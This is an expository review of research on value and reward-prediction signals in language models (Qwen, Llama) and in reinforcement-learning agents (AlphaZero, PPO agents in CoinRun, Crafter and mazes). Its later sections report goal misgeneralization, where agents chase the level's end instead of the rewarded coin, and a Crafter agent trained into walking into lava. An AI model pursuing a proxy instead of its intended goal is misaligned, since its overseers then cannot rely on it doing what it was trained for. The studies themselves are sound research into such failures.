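The easiest value signal to look for in a language model is an estimate of whether it will succeed. When a program can check the answer to a problem, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The state value partway through an answer is then the probability that the model will answer correctly, which a researcher can estimate by letting the model finish the same partial answer many times. Three groups have found activity that tracks expected success, or errors in predicting it, in tasks ranging from mathematics problems to simple games played for points.

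### Predicting success from a few units

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, worked mainly with versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Their value probe takes the activations at one layer and passes them through a small network of its own, with 1,024 hidden units, to produce an estimate $V$ of the chance of success. At every token the estimate should agree with the one before, and after the last token it should agree with the reward $r$. For an answer of $T$ tokens, training therefore reduces the sum of squared prediction errors:

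$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})\big)^2 + \big(r - V(s_T)\big)^2$$

The discount factor here is so close to 1 that it hardly matters. Suppose a right answer takes three tokens and the probe's four estimates are 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. The errors are 0.1, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, and their squares add up to 0.15.

The researchers then tested the probe just before the model began its answer. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher estimate to a problem the model goes on to solve than to one it goes on to fail. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They ranked the activations by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe's hidden units, then dropped the lowest-ranked. The AUC stayed roughly level even after they dropped 99%. Each layer of the 7-billion-weight Qwen model passes on 3,584 numbers per token, so about 36 of them were enough.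 Xu and colleagues call these "value neurons", although each is a single number in the residual stream and has no cell-like structure. They also found such units in Llama and Phi models, and in coding and instruction-following tasks.

A level curve shows that a small set of units is enough for the prediction, but not that the other units lack the information. The prediction itself is also modest. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the AUC was:

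| Predictor of success | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value units | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on the whole layer | 0.60 |
| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.52 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.48 |

The length of the question predicted success nearly as well as the value units did, and in the smallest Qwen model it did better on both sets of questions. The units may therefore partly reflect how hard a problem looks rather than how likely the model is to solve it. Comparing two models with different strengths on the same questions would help separate the two. The AUC was mostly above 0.8 by the end of an answer, when the model's reasoning is available to the probe.

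### What happened when the researchers removed the units

To find out whether the model depends on these units, Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1% in one layer at a time and tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The intact model solved 75.2% of them. The table gives the percentage solved after each ablation.

| Units zeroed | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
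|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value units | 37.0 | 13.6 | 29.4 | 1.2 | 20.3 |
| Random units | 77.0 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 74.6 |
| Units chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 75.2 | 76.4 |
| Units chosen by Wanda, a standard measure of importance | 74.8 | 48.2 | 67.0 | 73.4 | 65.8 |

Zeroing the value units of layer 2 had little effect on factual recall but lowered accuracy on mathematics and science questions. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on a second set of mathematics problems and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. On two tests of factual knowledge, it rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. The researchers tentatively take this as a sign that the units are specifically related to reward.

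The length of the answers could explain the same pattern. A mathematics solution may need a hundred steps, and one bad error can ruin it, whereas stating a fact takes a few words. If the damage caused such an error in 1% of steps, a 100-step solution would avoid one with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and a five-step answer would avoid one about 95% of the time. The researchers also ran the factual tests only for layer 2, where the damage to mathematics was mildest.

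The size of the effect is a reason for doubt. A model that had lost only its estimate of success should misjudge which problems it can solve, or persist with a bad approach. There is no obvious reason for it to also lose its mathematical ability and score 1.2%. Zeroing these units more likely disrupts something general. For instance, a few units in a language model often have far larger activations than the rest, and removing them can disrupt the later layers regardless of what the units encode.

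In the revised version of the paper, Xu and colleagues call the ablations preliminary and name two possible confounds. One is this overlap with units that have large activations, and the other is that probes trained on different sets of answers might select different units. In an appendix, they partly test the overlap by zeroing four other groups of components in layer 2 that earlier work had identified as unusually large or influential. Zeroing the most damaging group lowered accuracy on MATH500 to 65.8%, compared with 37.0% for the value units, so those groups don't account for the whole effect. A stricter control would zero random units with activations as large as those of the value units.

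The appendices test how stable the selection is by comparing the original Qwen model with two versions that different teams had trained further by reinforcement learning. For the top 1%, the original model's value units overlapped with those of the two later versions by 0.28 and 0.29, measured as the number of shared units divided by the number in at least one of the two sets. For two sets of 36, that means about 16 shared units, where chance would give fewer than one. The selection is clearly not random, but more than half of the set changes between the original model and each later version. It is still unknown how much the set would change if the researchers retrained the probe on new answers from the same model. The paper still lists both confounds as unresolved, and it acknowledges an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson but does not give its results.

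### A direction for being on the right track

Ablating a few dozen units is a crude test. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) instead looked for a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B, a later model in the same family, and steered the model along it. They intended the direction to represent how likely the model's current approach is to achieve its goal.

They built it from 300 guessing games. In each game, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. The player has up to five attempts at each paragraph. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model from Anthropic, wrote the player's turns, which let the researchers decide when the player would work out the rule. Qwen then processed the finished games. In the first paragraph after the discovery, the player knows the rule and satisfies it at a particular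 token, so success is more secure after that token than before it. If the rule calls for a dash, the comparison is between the words after the dash and the words before it:

$$v = \text{average over games of } \left(\bar{h}_{\text{after}} - \bar{h}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over those words. To get a reading for any other text, the researchers compute the cosine similarity between $v$ and the activation at each token, then average the results. In games with 25 new rules, readings from their main layer separated words before success from words after it with a score above 0.95, on the same scale as the AUC.

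But in all of these games, the words after success also come later in the paragraph, so the direction could partly encode position. In more informative tests outside the games, the model attempted 455 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and the researchers then asked whether it thought its answer was correct. The value reading was higher on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the pattern reversed, so the direction does not simply represent agreement. Readings taken before the model replied also distinguished confident cases from unconfident ones, with a score above 0.75. These results link the direction to the confidence the model reports, which may differ from its actual chance of being right.

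Models sometimes backtrack, writing something like "Wait" and changing course. The reading was also lower on average in the 1,584 of 4,550 attempts at the AIME problems that contained such phrases, and it dropped sharply around the moment of backtracking.

Tests on code gave more mixed results. Readings were generally higher for correct solutions to programming problems than for versions with bugs, but shortening the variable names to single letters, which makes code harder to follow but not wrong, lowered the readings more than bugs did. The direction therefore seems to respond to how orderly and familiar the code looks, as well as to whether it will work.

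Steering gave the clearest evidence that the model uses the direction. When the researchers pushed the activations towards high value, the model more often wrote that a partial solution would turn out correct, backtracked less, and produced code with fewer lines and comments. Pushing towards low value had the opposite effects, and some programs contained long, rambling comments. Steering along the same direction in several nearby layers had similar effects.

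Jiang and colleagues also tested whether training on preferences would change the readings. They used direct preference optimization on 50 copies of the model, training each to favour one word. A copy might learn to choose "accordion" from a list of four or five items. They then put each item in turn into the model's answer. The favoured word had the highest reading in 21% of trials before training, about chance level, and in 36.2% after.

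The effect spread to unrelated work. When the researchers told 20 of these copies to use their favoured word in variable names, the copies wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as if someone had steered them towards high value. Other words did not have this effect. Copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer code when they had to use it.

### Prediction errors in answers and games

If a model's activations represent its chance of success, they might also represent changes in that chance. To look for these changes, Xu and colleagues split mathematics answers into paragraphs. At the end of each paragraph, they had the model continue several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. The prediction error is the change in this success rate over a paragraph. If 2 of 8 continuations succeed before a paragraph and 7 of 8 succeed after it, the error is about +0.63.

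They trained a second probe to predict these errors from the average activations in each paragraph. A small fraction of the units, which they named "dopamine neurons", predicted the errors about as well as all the units together. One unit in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail, and dipped when the model made a mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve.

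The match is weaker than individual examples suggest. The researchers trained and tested only on paragraphs where the error was larger than 0.3 in either direction. Even then, the correlation with the true errors, averaged across layers of the 7-billion-weight model, was 0.28. With a cutoff of 0.1, it was 0.15. The signal still helped when models wrote four candidates for each next paragraph and a program kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random candidate. But an outside program made that choice, so the result doesn't show that the model itself uses the signal.

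A test of whether the two kinds of unit work together is also inconclusive. Zeroing value units in earlier layers disrupted the pattern in the layer 5 unit, while zeroing random units did not. But the researchers zeroed 20% of the units, and a model that can no longer reason properly would probably show changes in many later signals.

Better evidence for prediction errors comes from models that learn a game from their prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) studied Meta's Llama 3 70B. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a mixture of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They searched for features that matched the prediction errors of a simple reinforcement-learning program. That program learns Q-values, which are the total future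 rewards expected from taking particular actions in particular situations.

In the first game, the model chose left or right, which led to an apple or an orange, then chose left or right again and received points. Only the second choice earned points directly, so to play well the model had to learn the value of the first from what followed. The model usually improved over 30 rounds. Q-learning described its choices better than a rule that considered only immediate points or one that repeated past actions. One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error, and its activation jumped when the researchers unexpectedly changed the points or the effects of the choices.

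Switching off this feature made the model score fewer points and behave less like a Q-learner. The model did not become less like a Q-learner when the researchers instead switched off the feature in the same layer least related to prediction errors. When they reversed and greatly amplified the prediction-error feature, features in later layers matched the Q-values and prediction errors less well.

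In the second game, the model was shown a Q-learning program's moves around a five-by-five grid and predicted the next one. It predicted better when the prompt gave the program's true rewards than when it gave random ones. Four features had correlations of at least 0.75 with the program's prediction errors. Switching them off made the model's predictions much worse, while switching off control features made little difference. A simpler strategy, copying the moves from the program's most successful round, explained the results well in the small grid. In a larger grid with random starting points, that strategy did no better than chance, but the model still learned to predict the moves.

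A search through thousands of features will find some matches by chance. Demircan and colleagues ran the same search for rival quantities and generally found weaker matches, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall result. They also repeated most of the analyses in two other large models, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, and got broadly similar results, although neither model played the first game as well as Llama.

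Their third task involved no rewards. The model read a sequence of words produced by a random walk on a hidden map, where each word had four neighbours. A learner can use prediction errors here to estimate how often each word will appear soon. Features in the model correlated at about 0.60 with these errors, compared with 0.18 for a measure of how surprising each single step was. Switching off the best-matching feature lowered the model's next-word accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% (the best possible score was 25%). So a signal with the form of a prediction error may concern only what will happen next, not whether it is good.

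### Expecting success and wanting it

Expected success is only one part of what makes an option attractive. In the simplest case, the expected worth of a task is

$$\text{expected worth} = p \times w$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $w$ is how much success is worth to the chooser. In the juice experiments, the monkey reliably got the drink it chose, so $p$ was close to 1 and the experimenters varied $w$. In the mathematics experiments, every right answer earned 1, so $w$ was fixed and only $p$ varied. The two kinds of experiment measured different parts of the product.

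Suppose that a model can reformat a table or write a story for a client, and that a successful story is worth three times as much to it as a finished table:

| Task | Chance of success | Worth of success | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat a table | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Write a story | 0.60 | 3 | 1.80 |

With the standard choice curve, the model would pick the story about 70% of the time. If a user assigned it the table instead, a signal for expected success would be higher than for the story. The model would be more confident about the task it likes less, so a researcher who mistook confidence for liking would rank the two tasks in the wrong order.

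Jiang and colleagues took readings for more than 57,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. The highest readings tended to come from narrow requests, such as extracting a number from a passage and returning it in a fixed format. The lowest included political questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China. Neither pattern appeared in the base model. But narrow requests are easier to satisfy, and the readings alone don't show which task the model would choose, so they aren't enough to conclude that post-training made the model enjoy data extraction and dislike politics.

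An experiment on the value axis separates the two more directly. The researchers took the original model, before any training on favoured words, and steered along the value axis only at the tokens naming one option in the user's list. If the axis encoded how much the model preferred that option, steering towards high value should have made the model choose it more often. Instead, the model chose it about 38% of the time with little or no steering, and less often with stronger steering in either direction.

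A second direction from the same guessing games did affect the choice. The researchers built this "boundary axis" by comparing the paragraph written after the player's first approval with the one written before it. Steering an option upwards along this axis raised its selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn the user's approval, while the value axis represents the assistant's confidence in what it is already doing. The boundary axis is closer to an offer value than the value axis is, although its effect is small.

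Training on favoured words supports the same conclusion, because the trained copies learned a strong preference without a matching change on the value axis. They chose their favoured word 88% of the time, up from 27%, yet that word had the highest value reading in only 36.2% of trials when it appeared in the answer. In the user's list, where the model would have to compare the options before choosing, the favoured word ranked highest in 19.3% of trials before training and 20.2% afterwards, in the ten copies that the researchers checked.

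Expected success may still play a part in decisions. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, discusses a similar signal that also affects backtracking, and suggests that a model might use it to decide whether to continue with its current approach or try another. If the current approach has a 30% chance of working and a fresh start has a 50% chance, the model should switch. It could do this roughly by comparing the signal for the current approach with a threshold. The signal would then be a decision-phase value, but only for strategies within a task, not for tasks or outcomes. Williams thinks this needs more evidence, and considers a separate "preference vector", which shifts choices between tasks, more like a common currency.

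Williams also distinguishes expected success from feeling good or bad. A calm chess player can follow the changing odds of winning with little pleasure or displeasure, and people often grow more anxious as they near a goal.

The simplest way to separate $p$ from $w$ would be to change the stakes, for example by offering 1 point for a correct answer to some problems and 10 points for others of the same difficulty. A signal for the chance of success should stay the same, while a signal for state value should rise with the points. Demircan and colleagues' first game comes closest to this test, because the points varied and the features tracked them. But the prompt instructed the model to get as many points as possible, so the features tracked what was valuable under the game's rules. In the grid, they tracked how well another player was doing. Neither result shows that the points mattered to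 the model apart from the task.

### Whether the names from neuroscience fit

"Value neuron" is a reasonable name if "value" means state value, but it is misleading if it suggests the cells that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found, which encoded how much a drink was worth. Xu and colleagues cite those cells as the biological counterpart, but the D1 neurons in mice are a closer match because their activity behaved like a learned estimate of future reward. The ablations also do not establish whether the units in Qwen are specialised for value.

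The term "dopamine neuron" implies more than the evidence supports. Activity in both brains and language models is related to the difference between new and old expectations, although the match is weak in mathematics answers and stronger in the games. Xu and colleagues limit the comparison to "analogies in computational role". They used supervised probes to find their units, whereas biologists can identify dopamine cells by their chemistry and connections without first checking whether the cells signal an error.

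The signals also have a different origin. In the mouse, the wiring that computes the error appears to be inborn. Llama 3 70B acquired its prediction-error features by learning to predict text, and the value units in Qwen overlap with those in the model before reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) trained models in a maze made of emoji with no obvious good or bad associations, and found a direction that separated rewarded moves from punished ones. Steering along it changed backtracking and confidence even in models that had never seen the maze, which suggests that reinforcement learning made use of a signal that was already there.

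The mouse experiments suggest a stricter test of the shared computation. When researchers stimulated D1 neurons steadily, dopamine cells fired a burst at the start and went quiet at the end. An experimenter could raise a model's value signal by a fixed amount for one stretch of an answer. If later layers subtract old expectations from new ones, the error signal should rise at the start of the stretch and fall at the end, a prediction too precise to test by zeroing a fifth of the units in a layer.

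Even a model that passed would lack a signal with dopamine's best-known role, changing the connections that produced the behaviour. Demircan and colleagues' features come closest, because switching them off impaired what the model learned from its prompt. But that learning exists only in the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. The error that changes the weights comes from the training software. An internal signal could still influence training indirectly, by helping the model reach answers that score well, but none of these studies tested this.

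## Value heads in reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers have to search a language model's activations to find an estimate of success. They don't have to search for one in many game-playing agents, because the designers built an output for state value and trained it to be accurate. No part of a brain is labeled as a value estimate in this way. But the label doesn't show whether the agent uses the prediction when it acts, and one very common kind of agent doesn't.

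### Two outputs on one network

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, has a typical design. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes 20 shared layers that turn the board position into 16,384 numbers, and two heads that take those numbers as input. The policy head gives each possible move a probability. The value head gives a single number, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

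Both heads learn from the program's own games. For each position, training reduces

$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

along with a small penalty on large weights. Here $z$ is the final result of the game, $v$ is the value head's prediction, $p_a$ is the policy head's probability for move $a$, and $\pi_a$ is the share of its effort that a look-ahead search spent on that move. If the value head predicted 0.4 and the program went on to win, the first term is $(1 - 0.4)^2 = 0.36$. The second term is smallest when the policy head's probabilities match the search's.

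Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a popular actor-critic method that works without a search. The critic learns by reducing the squared gap between its estimates and the rewards that follow. The actor learns from the advantage $\hat{A}_t$, which measures how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. PPO usually computes the advantage by adding up prediction errors, with later ones counting for less:

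$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the later errors fade. The actor then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\kappa_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\kappa_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where $\kappa_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had a probability of 20% and turned out well earns no further credit once its probability passes 24%, so one lucky batch of games cannot change the policy too much.

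When the actor and critic share layers, both losses update the same weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, warns that the shared layers can become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy, or the reverse. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared shared and separate networks on 16 video games. With PPO, separate networks did better, even when the shared network had four times as many weights.

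Garcin and colleagues explain the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent only needs to know whether the current part is defective to act well, but it needs to know how many parts are left to predict its future reward. A network that kept only what an ideal critic needs could not tell good parts from bad ones. Its best policy would be to reject everything, because accepting a defective part ends the game.

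A probe on layers shared by the policy and value heads will probably find value whether or not the policy head uses it, because the critic's loss trains those layers to represent it. Using separate networks doesn't fully solve this problem. Garcin and colleagues found 37% more information about value in a separate PPO actor than in a shared network, although nothing trained that actor to represent value. They attribute this mainly to the critic's influence on which situations the agent visits. Those situations contain more information about value, some of which passes into the actor's activations.

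### Agents that use the estimate and agents that do not

A Q-learning agent estimates the Q-value $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in the current situation $s$, and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. In a deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network produces the estimates and is trained to reduce their squared prediction errors, as *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018) explains. If the estimates are 3.0 for left and 3.2 for right, the agent goes right, but adding 0.3 to the estimate for left would make it go left. The estimates resemble the offer values that neuroeconomists look for in that the agent compares them to choose an action.

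AlphaZero uses its value head in a search. It explores possible continuations in its own calculations, and at each point follows the move with the highest score:

$$Q_a + c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n_a}$$

$Q_a$ is the average of the value head's outputs for the positions reached so far through move $a$, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried that move, $N$ is the total number of tries, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c = 1$ and $N = 100$. One move has a policy probability of 0.6, 80 tries and an average value of 0.10, so it scores about 0.17. Another has a policy probability of 0.1, 20 tries and an average value of 0.30, so it scores about 0.35. The search tries the second move next. If the positions beyond it keep getting good values, AlphaZero will eventually play it, even though the policy head gave the first move a higher probability.

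Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, can also play without the search. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), its policy head plays strongly by itself. The value head then has no effect on the moves. Whether the value head influences decisions therefore depends on the program around the network, even when the weights are the same.

In a PPO agent, the critic has no effect on actions once training ends. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata et al., 2020) examines a PPO agent whose last layer had ten outputs, one for value and nine for actions. Deleting the value output from the trained network would not change the other nine outputs.

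| Agent | Role of value in training | Role when the trained agent acts | Effect of deleting it after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The agent learns the value of each action | The agent takes the action with the highest value | The agent cannot choose |
| AlphaZero with search | Guides the search that the policy head learns from | Guides the search for a move | The search cannot judge positions |
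| PPO | Supplies the expectation that actions must beat | None | The agent acts exactly as before |

In Sripada's terms, the Q-learner and AlphaZero have decision-phase value, while a PPO agent has only learning-phase value, which is in its critic. The rats in Miller, Botvinick and Brody's experiment would belong in the last row, because their orbitofrontal cortex seemed to serve learning but not choice.

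Deleting the value output is a better test of whether value drives the agent's choices than steering is. In the network that Hilton and colleagues studied, the value output and the nine action outputs all read the same 512 numbers. Pushing those numbers along the value output's weights, $w_v$, raises the value, but it also changes each action's score by an amount proportional to $w_a \cdot w_v$, where $w_a$ is that action's weights. Unless these changes are equal for all nine actions, the agent will behave differently, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that value had driven its choices.

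### Chess knowledge in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned without human games, so it was unclear whether its network would contain anything a chess player would recognise. McGrath and colleagues used positions from human games to train linear probes for over a hundred concepts, at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player has both bishops, to the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives a position.

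Most concepts became easier to read from AlphaZero's network as training went on. After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's score from the tenth layer onwards. In the 12 cases where the probe rated White's position furthest above Stockfish's score, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search will find them, while AlphaZero's network seems to have taken them into account already.

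The researchers then asked how these concepts relate to the value head. They fitted its output with the formula

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

where $c$ lists how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one player has than the other, and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. The fitted weights settled close to the values that beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. When the researchers used broader concepts, the balance of pieces began to predict the value head's output after about 16,000 training steps, and the safety of the king and the mobility of the pieces only from about 32,000.

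Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, found the same order by comparing games between early and later versions before he saw these results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps estimated the worth of pieces only crudely, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

The fitted weights resemble the exchange rates between juices in that they put unlike things on a single scale, but nobody had to infer this scale from the program's choices. AlphaZero's reward, however, depends only on the result of the game. Five pawns are worth a rook only because, on average, they help about as much towards winning, so a player who can force checkmate by giving up a queen should do so.

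*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows with a mathematical example that an agent can perform badly when a useful means is mistaken for a goal. In the example, people judge situations by their state value, and a standard method for learning a reward function from those judgments learns a mixture of reward and value instead. An agent that maximises this mixture does badly by the true reward, and even slight mixing can be enough to cause this.

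McGrath and colleagues stress that probing shows correlation, not causation. Their piece weights summarise the value head's output over many positions and don't show that the network counts pieces. A piece may matter much more or less in a particular position than its usual value suggests. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a later study of AlphaZero, found that the program puts less emphasis on material than human players do.

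### When the critic and the policy disagree

In the game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps to the right, past buzzsaws, enemies and lava, to reach a coin at the end of the level. The coin is the only reward, so the critic's output is an estimate of the chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for the time it will take. Hilton and colleagues worked out which objects on the screen raised this estimate and which lowered it. Their method increases a layer's activations gradually from zero to their actual levels, and credits each activation with its share of the resulting change in value:

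$$\text{share}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha a)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations and $F$ is the part of the network that turns them into a value. The shares add up to $F(a) - F(0)$. Coins usually had positive shares, which the researchers call "good news", and buzzsaws had negative ones.

This made some of the critic's mistakes easy to explain. Its estimate once rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin. Another time, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the agent itself, crouching against a mottled background, resembled a buzzsaw.

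The researchers also removed the direction that marked buzzsaws from the layers that the two heads share. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels by hitting a buzzsaw, up from 0.37%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. So analyzing the value output had led them to a direction that the policy needed. This doesn't mean that the policy used the value estimate, because both heads need information about where the buzzsaws are, for different reasons.

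Hilton and colleagues noticed a weakness in reading a critic this way. Every level ends with a coin and a long wall. If reaching the end should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and nothing during training would distinguish the two.

Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to collect a coin that always lay beside the end wall of a level, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

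The critic's estimate did not track the rewarded coin either. It depended on the wall at the end of the level, whereas the policy moved right. The researchers compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The output was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and fell beyond it, yet the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

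An invented example shows how this can happen. A corridor has three squares, and moving right from square 3 collects a coin worth 10 from the end wall. The discount factor is 0.9. After training, the policy always moves right, and the critic correctly gives the squares values of 8.1, 9 and 10. But the critic bases its estimates on the distance to the wall. The experimenter then moves the coin to the left of square 1 and makes the wall passable, with more corridor beyond it. Suppose the critic outputs 3 on the first unfamiliar square.

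| Square | Critic's estimate | The policy's move | The move towards the highest estimate | Reward the policy will collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | Right | Right | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | Right | Right | 0 |
| 3, beside the wall | 10 | Right | Stay | 0 |
| 4, beyond the wall | 3 | Right | Left | 0 |

The critic and the policy agree until square 3, and neither leads to the coin. The step through the wall produces a prediction error of $0 + 0.9 \times 3 - 10 = -7.3$. During training, such an error would make moving right from square 3 less likely and lower the critic's estimate there. After training, nothing computes the error, so the disagreement can last indefinitely. A Q-learner couldn't have this disagreement, because it chooses its actions using the same numbers that predict its reward. It could still head for the wrong place if those numbers were wrong.

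The experiment shows only that the two parts of the agent extrapolate differently, since a passable wall was new to both. It doesn't show that either part contains the agent's real goal. The critics in the two CoinRun studies also seem to differ, since coins usually raised the value in one and made no clear difference in the other. The studies used slightly different versions of the game, different networks and different methods, any of which could explain this.

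Langosco and colleagues' results have led to work on preventing goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ways of choosing training levels in simple grid worlds. Agents trained on levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible score learned more robust goals than agents trained on randomly chosen levels.

### What a value head's number mixes together

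A value head's prediction depends on what earns reward, how skilled the current policy is, and what the situation allows, so even an accurate prediction does not identify the agent's goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, an output of 0.81 could mean a guaranteed reward of 1 after two further steps, an 81% chance of an immediate reward of 1, or a guaranteed immediate reward of 0.81. A better policy would raise the output without changing the goal.

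*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) describes a PPO agent trained in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earned 1 point the first time it reached each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. It also gained or lost 0.1 points with each point of health. Because each achievement earned a point only once, the critic's output started high and fell to nearly zero as the agent succeeded. Reading the output as a measure of how well the agent was doing would therefore give the opposite of the right answer.

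The agent had no memory, so the critic had to estimate the remaining reward some other way. The researchers suspected that it used the agent's inventory. They took observations from early and late in 10,000 games and swapped the inventories. In 89.1% of the pairs, the late inventory gave a lower estimate than the early one in both scenes.

They also changed other details and checked whether the critic's estimates followed the rules of the game.

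| What the researchers expected | How often the critic agreed |
|---|---|
| A diamond with the iron pickaxe needed to mine it has a higher value than either alone or neither | 95.6% |
| Iron with the stone pickaxe needed to mine it has a higher value than either alone or neither | 87.7% |
| A ripe plant has a higher value than an unripe one, which the agent cannot yet eat | 99.3% |
| Water nearby adds most to the value when the agent is both thirsty and in poor health | 82.3% |

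The water result resembles what happens when monkeys drink until they tire of a juice. But water matters mainly because the agent loses points when its health drops. The researchers chose most of the test scenes from moments just before the agent succeeded, and they trained only one agent with these rewards, so the percentages may not hold for other scenes or agents.

The agent walked into lava in 69% of its games. Lava ended the game without a penalty, while running out of food or water drained health and lost the agent points. Once the achievements had run out, staying alive offered little reward. Losing a point of health and regaining it ten steps later is worth $-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about −0.01. When the researchers trained another agent with a 2-point penalty for dying, it did not walk into lava, and it collected diamonds and ate ripe plants more often.

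Naderi and colleagues call states with a negative predicted value "depressed" and compare the agent to people who have lost their sense of meaning. Their evidence supports the simpler explanation that training made the agent more likely to walk into lava because doing so scored slightly better than starving. Just before the agent entered the lava, the critic's estimate was negative in 71.8% of cases and zero or positive in the rest. The critic had helped train this behaviour, but the policy did not use the critic's output to carry it out.

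### Goals inside the policy

If a trained PPO agent acts without its critic, anything that directs its behaviour must be in the policy. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for what directs behaviour in the policy of one of Langosco and colleagues' agents. This agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

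Mini and colleagues studied the agent's choices in about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese split off from the route to the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the split to the cheese, predicted the agent's choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even if the walking distance was the same.

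The researchers found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, whose activity marked where the cheese was. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the maze. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

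The researchers could also send the agent to places they chose. Raising one of that layer's 32,768 activations often made the agent go to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked best near the route to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

To turn the agent away from cheese, Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector represented how much the agent values cheese, adding it should normally have made the agent more likely to head for the cheese. They note that subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The vector therefore seems to encode the presence of cheese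 at a certain place, not how good cheese is. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

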